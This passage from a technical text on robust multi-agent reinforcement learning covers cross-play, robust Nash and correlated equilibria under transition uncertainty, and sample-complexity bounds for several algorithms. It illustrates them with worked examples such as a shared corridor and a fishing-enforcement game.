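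The theorems therefore apply best to trained agents that respond to private readings and keep learning together. Fixed policies from separate simulators can fail for the simpler reason that their designers never tested them together, as happened with the robots in the passage.

### Cross-play

Cross-play directly tests for this failure. Researchers train several groups of agents separately, then pair agents from different groups and compare their scores with those from self-play, in which agents from the same group play together.

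Suppose two robots in the passage score 10 if both keep left, 5 if both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. Ten training runs produce five pairs that keep left and five that keep right, so the average self-play score is 7.5. When robots from different runs meet, both keep left in 2/9 of pairings and both keep right in another 2/9, so the average cross-play score is 3.3. Every run uses the same simulator, so the whole drop occurs because there are two equilibria.

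To measure the effect of different models, the researchers also need a baseline from cross-play within each simulator. Suppose nine of ten runs in A's simulator learn left and nine of ten in B's learn right. Pairs of robots from different runs in A's simulator average 8, and those from B's average 4, so the baseline is the mean of the two, 6. Pairs with one robot from each simulator average 1.35. About 4.7 of the loss therefore comes from the difference between the simulators.

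Cross-play can also expose failures in games where the agents' interests conflict. If city A's officer played against city B's fisher, the officer would get 0, as it did when only the fisher adapted.

But cross-play would not reveal the loss in the global game. If every training run reached the cutoff of 1/2, all the robots would abstain at θ = 0.4. Self-play and cross-play would both score 0, even though joint investment would give each robot a payoff of 0.4. The researchers would have to compare the scores with the best joint payoff to find this loss.

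Cross-play also usually keeps the policies fixed, so it does not show whether the agents could learn to work together. After the robots collide in the passage, one could prevent another collision by changing sides, but if both change sides at once, they collide again.

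## Robust equilibrium: each agent plans for its own worst case

Robots trained in separate simulators can fail together because each learned its policy as if its own simulator were correct. Designers who distrust their simulator can specify a range of environments that the robots might meet and have each robot choose the policy with the best worst-case result over that range. The policies form a robust equilibrium if no robot can improve its own worst-case result by changing only its own policy.

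### From one-shot games to Markov games

Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced the idea in 2006 for one-shot games whose players do not know the payoffs exactly. In the older approach, which John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, players assign a probability to each possible version of the game. Aghassi and Bertsimas ask only for a set of possible versions. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, describe player $i$'s set by its shape $U_i$, which contains every parameter value the player considers possible, and a level $\delta_i$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the set towards the nominal value $\alpha_i^0$. The player then maximises its worst-case payoff:

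$$\rho_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = \min_{\alpha_i \in W_i} f_i(\alpha_i;\, x_i, x_{-i}), \qquad W_i = \delta_i U_i + (1-\delta_i)\,\alpha_i^0.$$

At level 0, this is the nominal game.

A stricter concept, the ex-post equilibrium, requires policies to be a Nash equilibrium in every version of the game. Every ex-post equilibrium is also a robust equilibrium, but many games have no ex-post equilibrium. In the fishing game, suppose the punishment probability could be anything from 0.044 to 0.054. Illegal fishing is better for the fisher at one end of this range and legal fishing is better at the other, so no pair of policies is an equilibrium across the whole range. The game still has a robust equilibrium, which we work out below.

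*Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* (Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall, 2011) extended the approach to discounted Markov games with any number of players and proved that an equilibrium exists. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied it to multi-agent reinforcement learning, after autonomous racing cars trained in simulation had performed poorly on real tracks. Its definition covers errors in both rewards and transitions, but its algorithms handle only uncertain rewards. Shi and colleagues focus on uncertain transitions and let each agent have its own uncertainty set.

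### The uncertainty set and the robust value

In Shi and colleagues' version, agent $i$ has a radius $\sigma_i$. Its uncertainty set $\mathcal U_i$ contains every transition kernel in which each row is within TV distance $\sigma_i$ of the matching nominal row. The agent's robust value for a joint policy $\pi$ is its value in the worst of these environments:

$$V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal U_i} V_i^{\pi,P}(s).$$

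The set contains infinitely many kernels, but each row can vary independently of the others. This is the rectangularity assumption, and it means that we can find the worst case one row at a time, working backwards from the last step:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(s)}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a) + \min_{P \in \mathcal U_i(h,s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s')\Big].$$

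This is the robust Bellman equation. With TV distance, the worst row comes from moving a total probability of $\sigma_i$ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one.

Take the corridor, with a simulator in which it jams with probability 0.5 if both robots go and never jams otherwise. With a radius of 0.2, the worst-case jam probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. If both robots go, each has a robust value of 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 9. In the other cases the second step is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robust payoffs are:

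| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 8, 8 | 8, 14 |
| **A goes** | 14, 8 | 9, 9 |

Going is better whatever the other robot does, so both robots go, as they did without any allowance for error. If the real jam probability is 0.7 when both go and 0 otherwise, each robot gets the 9 it planned for, but it could get 10 by waiting.

Zhang and colleagues allow a more general kind of set, in which the errors in different rows of the same state can depend on each other. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors and knows that exactly one is locked. An open door is worth 1 and a locked one 0. If we choose the worst case separately for each action, both doors count as locked and every policy has a robust value of 0. If we choose it for the state as a whole, one door is always open, and picking at random has a robust value of 1/2. Treating the rows separately simplifies the computation,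 but it can make agents plan for combinations of errors that cannot occur.

### Robust equilibria and their existence

A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies that satisfies

$$V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}),\sigma_i}(s)$$

for every agent $i$, state $s$ and alternative policy $\pi_i'$. A robust CCE is a joint recommendation rule that satisfies the same inequality for an agent that ignores the recommendations from the start. In a robust correlated equilibrium, no agent can raise its robust value by replacing recommended actions with others after seeing them. Shi and colleagues point out that all three are ordinary equilibria of the tables of worst-case payoffs. Every robust Nash equilibrium is therefore a robust correlated equilibrium, and every robust correlated equilibrium is a robust CCE.

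With a finite horizon, we can prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists by working backwards. The last step has no future, so each state has an ordinary payoff table, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The payoffs at that equilibrium become the future values for the step before. We use them to find each agent's worst row of transition probabilities for each joint action. This gives a new payoff table with its own equilibrium, and we repeat until the first step. Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, credit this argument to Blanchet and colleagues (2023).

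Discounted games have no last step, so the proof needs a different starting point:

1. Fix the policies of all agents except one. The remaining agent has a single-agent problem with a worst-case environment.
2. Discounting shrinks differences between provisional values by a factor of $\gamma$ at each update, so the robust Bellman equation for this problem has exactly one solution.
3. If two action rules in a state are both optimal against the worst case, any random mixture of them is too. The agent's best responses therefore form a convex set. The limit of a series of best responses is also a best response to the limit of the others' policies.
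4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues state the result for finite numbers of states and actions and for compact uncertainty sets, which are bounded and include their boundaries. Roch and Wang note that the second step fails when agents care about their average reward over an endless task, because the equation can then have several solutions. They use a different proof that an equilibrium exists, which assumes that the agents can get from any state to any other under every deterministic policy and every kernel in the set.

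None of these proofs gives a fast way to find a robust Nash equilibrium. With a radius of 0, a robust Nash equilibrium is an ordinary one, so finding a robust equilibrium is in general at least as hard as finding an ordinary one.

### One adversary for each agent

Zhang and colleagues describe the uncertainty as the choice of an imaginary player, "nature", that always plays against each agent. Shi and colleagues count one adversary per agent, which turns a game of $n$ agents into one of $2n$ players. Each adversary picks the environment that is worst for its own agent. Two adversaries can pick different environments at the same time, although the agents will all act in the same one.

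A zero-sum game therefore stops being zero-sum. Suppose two rivals each choose left or right. They draw if they choose the same side, and otherwise each wins with probability 0.5 in the simulator. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so both rivals have an expected payoff of 0 in every cell of the nominal table, and every pair of policies is an equilibrium.

Now give both players a radius of 0.2. On the same side, each plans for a 0.2 chance of losing instead of drawing, which is worth −0.2. On different sides, each plans for its chance of winning to be 0.3, which is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4:

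| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: left** | −0.2, −0.2 | −0.4, −0.4 |
| **Player 1: right** | −0.4, −0.4 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Both players now want to choose the same side, even though one's gain is still the other's loss in every possible environment. The robust game has two equilibria without randomisation, "both left" and "both right", and a third in which both players choose at random and each has a robust value of −0.3. If player 1 chooses left as in the first equilibrium and player 2 chooses right as in the second, the result is not an equilibrium, whereas combining policies from two equilibria in this way always gives another equilibrium in an ordinary zero-sum game.

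Roch and Wang trace the problem to the failure of the usual equality between what one player can guarantee and what the other can hold it to. With $V$ as player 1's payoff,

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\min_{P} V_P^{\pi_1,\pi_2} \;\neq\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}\max_{P} V_P^{\pi_1,\pi_2}.$$

In the game between the two rivals, the left side is −0.3 and the right side is 0.3. Robust planning therefore removes the single value that kept the outcomes of zero-sum games from jumping when the environment changed.

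### The fishing game with a radius of 0.005

Shi and colleagues solve the fishing game with both players allowing for an error of up to 0.005 in the punishment probability $p$. In city A, where the nominal value is 0.049, the worst case for an illegal fisher is 0.054, so illegal fishing is worth −20 × 0.054 = −1.08 a round. In city B, the worst case is 0.056 and illegal fishing is worth −1.12. Legal fishing is worth −1, so the fisher chooses it in both cities.

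The officer then stays in, because a patrol during legal fishing has a payoff of 0. The robust equilibrium is legal fishing without patrols in both cities, with payoffs of −1 and 1. Only the fisher's radius affects this result, not the officer's, because a patrol during illegal fishing would give the officer at least 2.888 even in the worst case, far more than staying in.

Shi and colleagues present the example as evidence that robust equilibria stay consistent across similar environments. But this consistency depends on the rewards being uncertain. If the rewards were known and only the transitions were uncertain, the fisher's reward for illegal fishing in city A would still be −0.98 a round. Since the punishment count does not affect equilibrium payoffs, the two cities would keep their opposite equilibria at any radius.

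Even with uncertain rewards, the flip has only moved. A fisher with a radius of 0.005 fishes illegally if the nominal $p$ plus 0.005 is below 0.05, so the new threshold is 0.045. Consider two more cities, with nominal values of 0.0449 and 0.0451:

| Nominal $p$ | Worst-case value of illegal fishing | Robust equilibrium | Officer's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0449 | −0.998 | Illegal fishing, patrols | 2.910 |
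| 0.0451 | −1.002 | Legal fishing, no patrols | 1 |

These cities differ in $p$ by only a tenth as much as A and B do, yet the officer's payoffs again differ by about 1.9. For any radius below 0.05, a flip occurs at a nominal value of 0.05 minus the radius. A robust equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with worst-case payoffs, and that game can also have a threshold.

Designers who want consistent behavior across particular cities could use one uncertainty set for all of them. With a shared range from 0.0399 to 0.0501, the fisher chooses the legal option in both new cities because the worst case is the same. A shared set makes the robust games identical, so they have the same equilibria. But the designers would have to know in advance which cities to include, and if the game had several equilibria, separately trained agents might still reach different ones.

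### Equal uncertainty about every payoff changes nothing

Caution changed the fisher's choice because the uncertainty affected illegal fishing and left legal fishing alone. Suppose instead that each of agent $i$'s payoffs in a one-shot game could be off by up to $c_i$ in either direction, independently of the others. In the worst case, every payoff is $c_i$ lower. The probabilities of the joint actions add up to 1, so for any joint policy $\pi$,

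$$\min_u \sum_a \pi(a)\,u_i(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,u_i^0(a) - c_i,$$

where $u_i^0$ is the nominal payoff. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's value cannot change which policy is best, so the game's Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are exactly the same as before. This is what happened in the corridor, where a radius of 0.2 on every row subtracted 2 from every cell.

In the cooperation game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if the bonus ε for defecting on a cooperator is zero or negative. When each agent plans for its own worst case, this threshold depends on which payoffs are uncertain. If every payoff could be off by 0.05, the threshold stays at 0. If only the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is uncertain, the threshold rises to 0.05. If only the payoff for mutual cooperation is uncertain, the threshold falls to −0.05.

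An equal TV radius on every row can lower some payoffs more than others. For the two rivals, it lowered the payoff by 0.2 on the same side and by 0.4 on different sides. The drop was smaller on the same side because that row leads to a certain draw, so there is no chance of winning to take away.

Uncertainty can also create equilibria. Crespi and colleagues study two firms that each choose how much to produce. Without uncertainty, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both firms produce the same amount. With a simple uncertainty set and enough uncertainty, the game can have several equilibria, including some in which one firm produces more than the other. They also prove that, under regularity conditions, a robust equilibrium moves smoothly to a Nash equilibrium of the nominal game as the uncertainty vanishes.

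### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee of a robust equilibrium follows directly from the definition of a minimum. If the deployed kernel $P$ lies in agent $i$'s uncertainty set and all the agents follow $\pi$, then

$$V_i^{\pi,P}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i}(s).$$

This holds for any joint policy. In a robust equilibrium, it is also true that no agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by changing only its own policy.

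The first premise is that the deployed environment lies in the set, which requires every row to be within the radius. In the corridor with a radius of 0.2, two robots that both go are guaranteed 9 each, but they get 8 each if the real jam probability is 0.8. Because the policies are fixed, the shortfall is proportional to how far the environment lies outside the set.

The second premise, that the others keep their policies, can fail even when the simulator is perfect. In city A, the robust equilibrium has the fisher fishing legally for −1 a round, but illegal fishing actually yields −0.98. A fisher who learned the true punishment rate would gain 0.02 by switching to illegal fishing. The officer would still get 1 by staying in, so its guarantee would hold, but it could now gain 1.902 by patrolling. If both kept adapting, they would return to city A's ordinary equilibrium, and the two cities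 would differ again.

However, the fisher may never find out, because someone who always fishes legally observes no punishments and so learns nothing about $p$. The robust equilibrium could therefore last a long time in city A, unless the fisher tries fishing illegally or learns about $p$ from another source.

In the corridor, the same kind of departure is harmful. Suppose the designers are uncertain only about the case where both robots go, and consider jam probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. The robust payoffs are 9 each if both go and 10 each if both wait. If only one goes, it gets 16 and the other gets 10. "A goes, B waits" is a robust equilibrium that guarantees A 16.

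Suppose the simulator's jam probability of 0.5 is correct, and B learns this. If B also goes, it raises its own payoff from 10 to 11 and cuts A's from 16 to 11. A then gets 5 less than its guarantee, even though the environment is the one at the centre of its uncertainty set. A can protect itself against both B's choices and the environment only by waiting, which earns it 10 whatever B does.

We can also bound how much an agent could gain by departing. For any policy $\pi_i'$ that agent $i$ might switch to, write $\pi' = (\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$. Then

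$$V_i^{\pi',P} - V_i^{\pi,P} \;\le\; V_i^{\pi',P} - V_i^{\pi,\sigma_i} \;\le\; V_i^{\pi',P} - V_i^{\pi',\sigma_i}.$$

The first step uses the guarantee, and the second uses the definition of a robust equilibrium. The gain is therefore at most the difference between what the new policy would really earn and what it would earn in the worst case. For the fisher in city A, this bound is 1.08 − 0.98 = 0.10, and the actual gain is 0.02.

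With rewards between 0 and 1 and horizon $H$, the earlier bound for fixed policies limits this difference to $\sigma_i H(H-1)$, because two kernels in the set can be up to $2\sigma_i$ apart in each row. The same bound holds for an ordinary simulator equilibrium if the deployed rows are within $\sigma_i$ of the nominal ones. Robust planning guarantees each agent a minimum payoff while the others' policies stay fixed, but these bounds do not show that it makes the agents any less likely to gain by changing policy.

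### Choosing the radius and the price of caution

Crespi and colleagues define the opportunity cost of uncertainty as the extra payoff a player could get by reducing its uncertainty while its opponents' actions stay the same. They prove that a robust equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the nominal game, where ε is this opportunity cost. In city A, the opportunity cost is 0.02 for the fisher and 0 for the officer. With a nominal $p$ of 0.0451, the fisher's rises to 0.098, because the fisher fishes legally for a payoff of −1 when illegal fishing would yield −0.902.

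Because the definition holds the opponents' actions fixed, it can leave out most of the effect of caution on payoffs. In city A, the officer's payoff falls from 2.902 at the ordinary equilibrium to 1 at the robust one, entirely because the fisher is more careful.

Caution can also make every agent better off. In the sharing game, a bonus of 0.01 for keeping leads both agents to keep and get only 0.01 each. Suppose both instead plan for any bonus from −0.01 to 0.03. In the worst case, keeping loses 0.01, so both agents share and get 1 each, giving up only the 0.01 bonus.

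This is an example of a second result by Crespi and colleagues, that any given ε-equilibrium is a robust equilibrium under some form of uncertainty. The choice of uncertainty set can therefore determine the outcome, so designers need a reason for their choice beyond wanting to be safe.

Designers can use data to justify the radius for sampling error. After 100 trials in which the corridor jams 70 times, a radius of about 0.09 around the observed rate covers the true rate with 95% confidence. To cover 1,000 such rows at once with the same confidence, the radius must be about 0.19. To justify a radius for errors in the simulator's physics, designers need measurements from the real system or similar ones.

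In long tasks, even a small radius can make agents extremely cautious, because the worst case can occur at every step. The robot from the earlier example earns 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps and never breaks down in the simulator. With a radius of 0.01, its robust value is only about 100, so it would take an immediate reward of 150 over starting work. If the true chance of breaking down is 0.002 per step, the work is worth 432, and the robot gives up 282 by taking the immediate reward. With a radius of 0.002, it would have correctly chosen to work.

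A radius that is too small gives little protection. Shi and colleagues criticize earlier work by Ma and colleagues (2023) on this point, because its theory allows only a very small radius when the target accuracy is high or some transitions are rare. The robust game can then be nearly the same as the ordinary one.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. A TV radius of 0.2 made the robots plan for a jam in the corridor even when neither entered it. This lowered the value of waiting as much as that of going, so neither robot changed its choice. Shi and colleagues list other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if the new row gives any probability to a next state that has zero probability in the nominal row. With a KL radius of about 0.082, the jam probability could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 when both robots go, but would stay at 0 otherwise. "Both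 go" would then no longer be an equilibrium, because waiting would be worth 10 and going only 9.

The same property is a weakness when the simulator leaves out something that can happen. The working robot's simulator has no breakdowns, so no KL radius, however large, would make the robot plan for one. A TV radius would, but it would also make the robot plan for physically impossible failures. Designers who know which parts of their simulator are unreliable can avoid this choice by giving the rows for those parts a large radius and the others a small one or none.

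## The samples and computation needed to find a robust equilibrium

We could compute the corridor's robust payoffs in a few lines of arithmetic because we knew every row of the simulator's transition kernel. Designers can rarely read these rows in a large simulator, but they can put it in a chosen state, enter a joint action and see which state comes next. Each trial gives them one sample. Researchers call a simulator that allows this a generative model. To find a robust equilibrium, designers then collect samples and solve the game estimated from them. The number of samples and the amount of computation required can both grow exponentially with the number of agents.

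### Robust Nash value iteration

Shi and colleagues propose an algorithm, distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI). It draws the same number of samples for each combination of step, state and joint action, and uses the observed frequencies of the next states as the nominal kernel. It then works backwards through the estimated game, as in the proof that a robust equilibrium exists. At each step, it computes a table of worst-case payoffs for each state and finds an equilibrium of that table.

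To fill in the tables, it must find the worst row for each agent, state and joint action. The unknown is a whole probability distribution over next states. A standard result on optimisation, called duality, reduces it to a single number, a cap $\alpha$ on the future values. For a TV radius $\sigma$, an estimated row $\hat p$ and future values $V$, the worst case is

$$\max_{\min V \le \alpha \le \max V}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\min\{V(s'),\alpha\} - \sigma\,(\alpha-\min V)\Big\}.$$

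Suppose the next state is worth 0, 6 or 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the radius is 0.6. A cap of 10 gives 6.8 − 6 = 0.8, a cap of 6 gives 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2, and a cap of 0 gives 0. The worst-case value is the largest of these, 1.2. Computing the worst row directly gives the same result. That row shifts 0.5 of the probability from the best state and 0.1 from the middle state to the state worth 0, which leaves 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The best cap is always one of the future values, so a computer needs to try only those.

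(Shi and colleagues say that the direct problem becomes exponentially harder as the number of states grows. For TV distance this is too pessimistic, because sorting the states by value and moving probability from the top to the bottom solves it.)

Designers can aim for a robust Nash equilibrium, a robust correlated equilibrium or a robust coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Nobody knows an efficient way to find a robust Nash equilibrium in general, even in two-player zero-sum games, because these games stop being zero-sum when each player plans for its own worst case. Linear programming finds a CCE in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table has one entry per agent for each joint action. With ten robots and ten actions each, every state has ten billion joint actions.

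### The upper and lower bounds

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest radius of any agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps. Write $D = \min\{H, 1/\sigma_{\min}\}$. Shi and colleagues prove that DR-NVI finds an ε-robust equilibrium of any of the three kinds, with high probability, from about

$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

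samples, leaving out a constant and logarithmic factors. They also prove that some games defeat every algorithm that has fewer than about

$$\frac{S H^3 D \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, in the sense that it fails with probability at least 1/8. This lower bound assumes that the algorithm fixes in advance how often to sample each row.

The two bounds differ only in that the upper bound uses the product of the agents' action counts and the lower bound uses the largest count. The gap is a factor of 10 for two agents with ten actions each, and a factor of a billion for ten such agents. The lower bound uses problems in which only one agent has a real choice, so it does not show how much the interaction between agents adds to the number of samples needed.

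Robust planning needs no more samples than ordinary planning by the same method, and it needs fewer for larger radii. The bound for ordinary games has $H^4$ where the robust bound has $H^3D$. With 100 steps and a radius of 0.1, $D$ is 10, so the robust bound is a tenth of the ordinary one.

The saving comes from pessimism. Whatever the agents do, a worst-case row sends at least $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst next state. At most $1-\sigma$ of any difference between future values therefore carries back to the step before, and the spread between the best and worst state can never exceed

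$$1 + (1-\sigma) + (1-\sigma)^2 + \dots \le \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Values with a smaller spread are easier to estimate. But the agents in this example also plan as if their current actions had little effect beyond the next ten steps.

### Why the worst case does not average

In ordinary Markov games, the number of samples need not grow with the product of the action counts, at least when the goal is a CCE. Each agent keeps a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each of its actions, and improves it over many rounds. To test one of its own actions, it draws the other agents' actions from their current strategies and samples a single next state. The average of these samples estimates the action's value against the other agents. An agent with ten actions has ten averages to estimate in each state, however many other agents there are. An algorithm of this kind, Q-FTRL, needs about $SH^4\sum_i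 A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

Yue Wang gives a small example in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* of why this fails for TV sets. Two next states are worth 0 and 1, and the radius is 1/2. The other agents choose at random, so two joint actions are equally likely. The first leads with certainty to the state worth 0, and the second to the state worth 1. The worst-case value of the first joint action is 0. The worst-case value of the second is 1/2, because half the probability can move to the state worth 0. The agent's robust payoff is the average, 1/4.

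Suppose the agent instead pools the samples from both joint actions. It sees each state half the time, so its estimated row is (1/2, 1/2). With a radius of 1/2, all of the probability on the good state can move to the bad state, so the worst case is 0. Averaging the rows before taking the worst case gives a different answer from averaging the worst cases.

Using one sample at a time does not help either, because no rule that records a number after seeing one next state can be right on average for every row. To be right on the two rows whose next state is certain, the agent must record 0 for the first state and 1/2 for the second. On a row that leads to each state half the time, its records would then average 1/4, but that row's true worst case is 0.

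DR-NVI avoids this problem by estimating the row of every joint action separately, which is why the product appears in its bound. Researchers have avoided the product by changing where the uncertainty set is centred, changing its shape, or taking more samples from each row that comes up in play.

### Uncertainty sets around the averaged row

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to remove the product without limiting the radius to very small values. They average the nominal rows over the other agents' behaviour and use a TV ball around the result as the agent's uncertainty set, which they call fictitious. With this set, the agent's robust payoff in Wang's example is 0 by definition, and pooling samples is correct. The set depends on the policies as well as on the simulator, so it changes whenever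 another agent changes its policy. They nevertheless prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists.

The argument for the new sets comes from behavioural economics. In experiments, people facing unpredictable opponents seem to apply their caution to the average outcome of an action rather than to each possible reply. This is a reason to use such sets for predicting people, but a weaker one for designers whose agents are all machines and who mainly want protection against a wrong simulator.

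Agents keep that protection. If every deployed row is within $\sigma$ of its nominal row, the averaged deployed row is also within $\sigma$ of the averaged nominal row. The agent is therefore still guaranteed at least its robust value while the others keep their policies. That value may be lower than before, because the worst case of an average is never higher than the average of the worst cases. The two are sometimes equal. In the corridor, suppose the radius is 0.2, A goes and B tosses a coin. The worst-case jam probabilities for B's two actions are 0.7 and 0.2, which average 0.45. The averaged row's worst-case jam probability is also 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45.

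The equilibrium concept also changes slightly. In an ordinary CCE, we can treat the shared signal as selecting either a joint action or a set of independent policies, and the payoffs are the same. With fictitious sets the payoffs differ, and Shi, Gai and colleagues use the second interpretation. They calculate the agent's worst case for each set of policies the signal might select, then average over the signal.

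The paper's algorithm needs about $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ samples. This bound depends on the sum of the action counts $A_i$ instead of their product, but it has higher powers of $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ than earlier bounds. The paper notes that the bounds are not directly comparable, because its algorithm solves a different game.

### Contamination sets

Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate set for each joint action but change its shape. In a contamination set of level $R$, the next state follows the nominal row with probability $1-R$ and could be anything otherwise. To see why this helps, we can write the two worst cases in a similar form:

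- For contamination, it is $R \min V + (1-R)\times$ (the average of $V$ over the nominal row).
- For TV distance, it is $\sigma \min V + (1-\sigma)\times$ (the average of $V$ after removing the best $\sigma$ of the probability).

The worst case of an averaged row can differ from the average of the rows' worst cases when the best outcomes are removed, because different rows have different best outcomes. Contamination doesn't remove the best outcomes, so the two values are equal. In Wang's example with $R = 1/2$, the two joint actions have worst cases of 0 and 1/2, and the averaged row has a worst case of 1/4, which is their mean. A single sample per round is therefore enough again.

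Jiao and Li adapt Q-FTRL to these sets and find an ε-robust CCE from about

$$\frac{SH^3\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}\min\Big\{H,\frac1R\Big\}$$

samples. They also prove a lower bound with the largest action count in place of the sum. The sum is at most the number of agents times the maximum, so for a fixed number of agents no algorithm can do much better. Their result holds for any ε up to $H$, whereas the guarantees for DR-NVI and for fictitious sets require an ε of at most $\sqrt{D}$.

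This efficiency has a drawback. With one level $R$ for every row, the term $R\min V$ is the same for all states and actions at a given step, so it cannot affect any agent's choice. Without that term, the game is an ordinary Markov game in which the agents multiply future rewards by $1-R$ at each step. The equilibria that backward planning finds are therefore exactly those of a discounted game. Contamination makes agents care less about the future, but it does not steer them away from rows that the simulator predicts badly.

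This is an advantage in zero-sum games. The two rivals who each choose left or right began to prefer the same side once they planned with a TV radius of 0.2. With contamination at the same level, each expects −0.2 whichever sides they choose, so neither gains a new preference. The payoffs in every table still add up to a constant. Jiao and Li show that in two-player zero-sum games their algorithm also finds a robust Nash equilibrium, with the same number of samples.

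A contamination set also covers fewer errors than a TV ball of the same size. In the corridor, the simulator's jam probability when both robots go is 0.5 and the real one is 0.7. A TV radius of 0.2 covers this, but contamination of 0.2 allows a jam probability of at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. The designers would need $R = 0.4$ to cover it. The same level would apply to every other row, so both robots would plan for a 40% chance of a jam even if neither went.

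The set also requires every outcome to keep at least $1-R$ of its nominal probability, so if the simulator gives a 0.1% chance to an event that never happens in deployment, the set includes the true row only when $R = 1$. Designers could target the caution better by setting a different $R$ for each row, and a single sample would still give the right answer on average. However, Jiao and Li prove their bound only for the same $R$ in every row.

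### One batch of samples for all the agents

Wang keeps the original TV sets and takes several samples from one row in each round. The algorithm works backwards through the steps. In each state it runs the following procedure many times:

1. Each agent draws an action from its current mixed strategy.
2. The simulator runs the resulting joint action $n$ times from that state.
3. Each agent uses the observed frequencies to estimate its worst case, with its own radius and its own future values.
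4. Each agent adjusts the weight of the action it played, according to the result.

All agents share the same batch, so adding agents does not increase the number of samples per round. The algorithm builds a table of joint actions only at the last step, if at all, and Wang gives a way to avoid it there.

The batch has to be large because errors in an estimated worst case do not average out to zero. For example, the row that leads to values of 0 and 1 with equal probability has a worst case of 0 when the radius is 1/2. If the state with value 1 comes up 54 times in 100, the estimate is 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04. If it comes up 46 times, the estimate is 0, since the worst case cannot be negative. Over many batches of 100, the estimates average about 0.02, and averaging more batches of the same size does not reduce this error.

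Wang proves that the average error is at most the spread of the future values divided by $2\sqrt n$. This bound is 0.05 here and does not depend on the number of states, whereas estimating the whole row accurately in TV distance takes more samples as the number of states grows.

Halving the error takes a batch four times as large. Halving the uncertainty about which actions are best also takes four times as many rounds. The number of samples therefore grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, and the full bound is about

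$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $A_*$ is the largest number of actions of any agent. The number of agents appears only in a logarithm. The result covers CCE and not Nash equilibrium, so the agents need a shared signal when they act. The signal picks one of the training rounds at random, without telling the agents which, and recommends to each an action drawn from its strategy in that round.

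### How many agents make the new bound smaller

Wang compares this bound with the one for DR-NVI, which solves the same game. Dividing one by the other, the new bound is smaller when

$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*} > \frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Take ten steps, $D = 2$, ε = 1 and ten actions for each agent. The right side is 100 × 8 = 800. With $n$ agents the left side is $10^{n-1}$, which is 100 for three agents and 1,000 for four. Four agents are therefore enough. The table gives the number of samples per state for the four methods, without constants and logarithms:

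| Method | Three agents | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI, TV sets | 2 million | 20 million | 20 trillion |
| Shared batch, TV sets | 16 million | 16 million | 16 million |
| Fictitious TV sets | 60 million | 80 million | 200 million |
| Contamination sets | 60,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |

Only the first two rows concern the same game.

These settings favour the shared batch. With $D = 2$, the smallest radius is 1/2, so every agent plans for at least half of the probability in every row moving to the worst state. An ε of 1 is a tenth of the most an agent can earn in ten steps. With a radius of 0.05, $D$ is 10 and the crossing point moves from four agents to seven. With the original radius and an ε of 0.1, it moves to six.

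The constants matter even more. Wang's paper gives the exact number of rounds and the batch sizes, so we can calculate how many samples and how much storage the algorithm needs. For four agents, 100 states and 95% confidence, with the other settings as above and every radius equal to 1/2, it takes about 700 billion samples per state. At the first step, it runs about 64 million rounds in each state, with batches of about 1,600. Storing every agent's strategy from every round takes about 2.5 billion numbers for one state and step.

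Shi and colleagues do not give the constant in their bound. If it were 1 and the logarithms were equal, DR-NVI would need fewer samples for up to seven agents. The new bound shows that the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but it does not yet provide a practical method for small teams.

### Learning from existing data

A company may have only a log of past operations and no way to collect more data from a simulator. Designers can then confirm an equilibrium only if the log covers the joint actions the agents take in equilibrium and those that result when any one agent deviates.

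The designers can need data on far fewer joint actions than a full table contains. Suppose ten robots with two actions each play an equilibrium without randomisation. In a given state, the designers need data on only 11 of the 1,024 joint actions, namely the equilibrium one and the ten in which a single robot departs from it. But if every robot randomises over both its actions, all 1,024 can occur.

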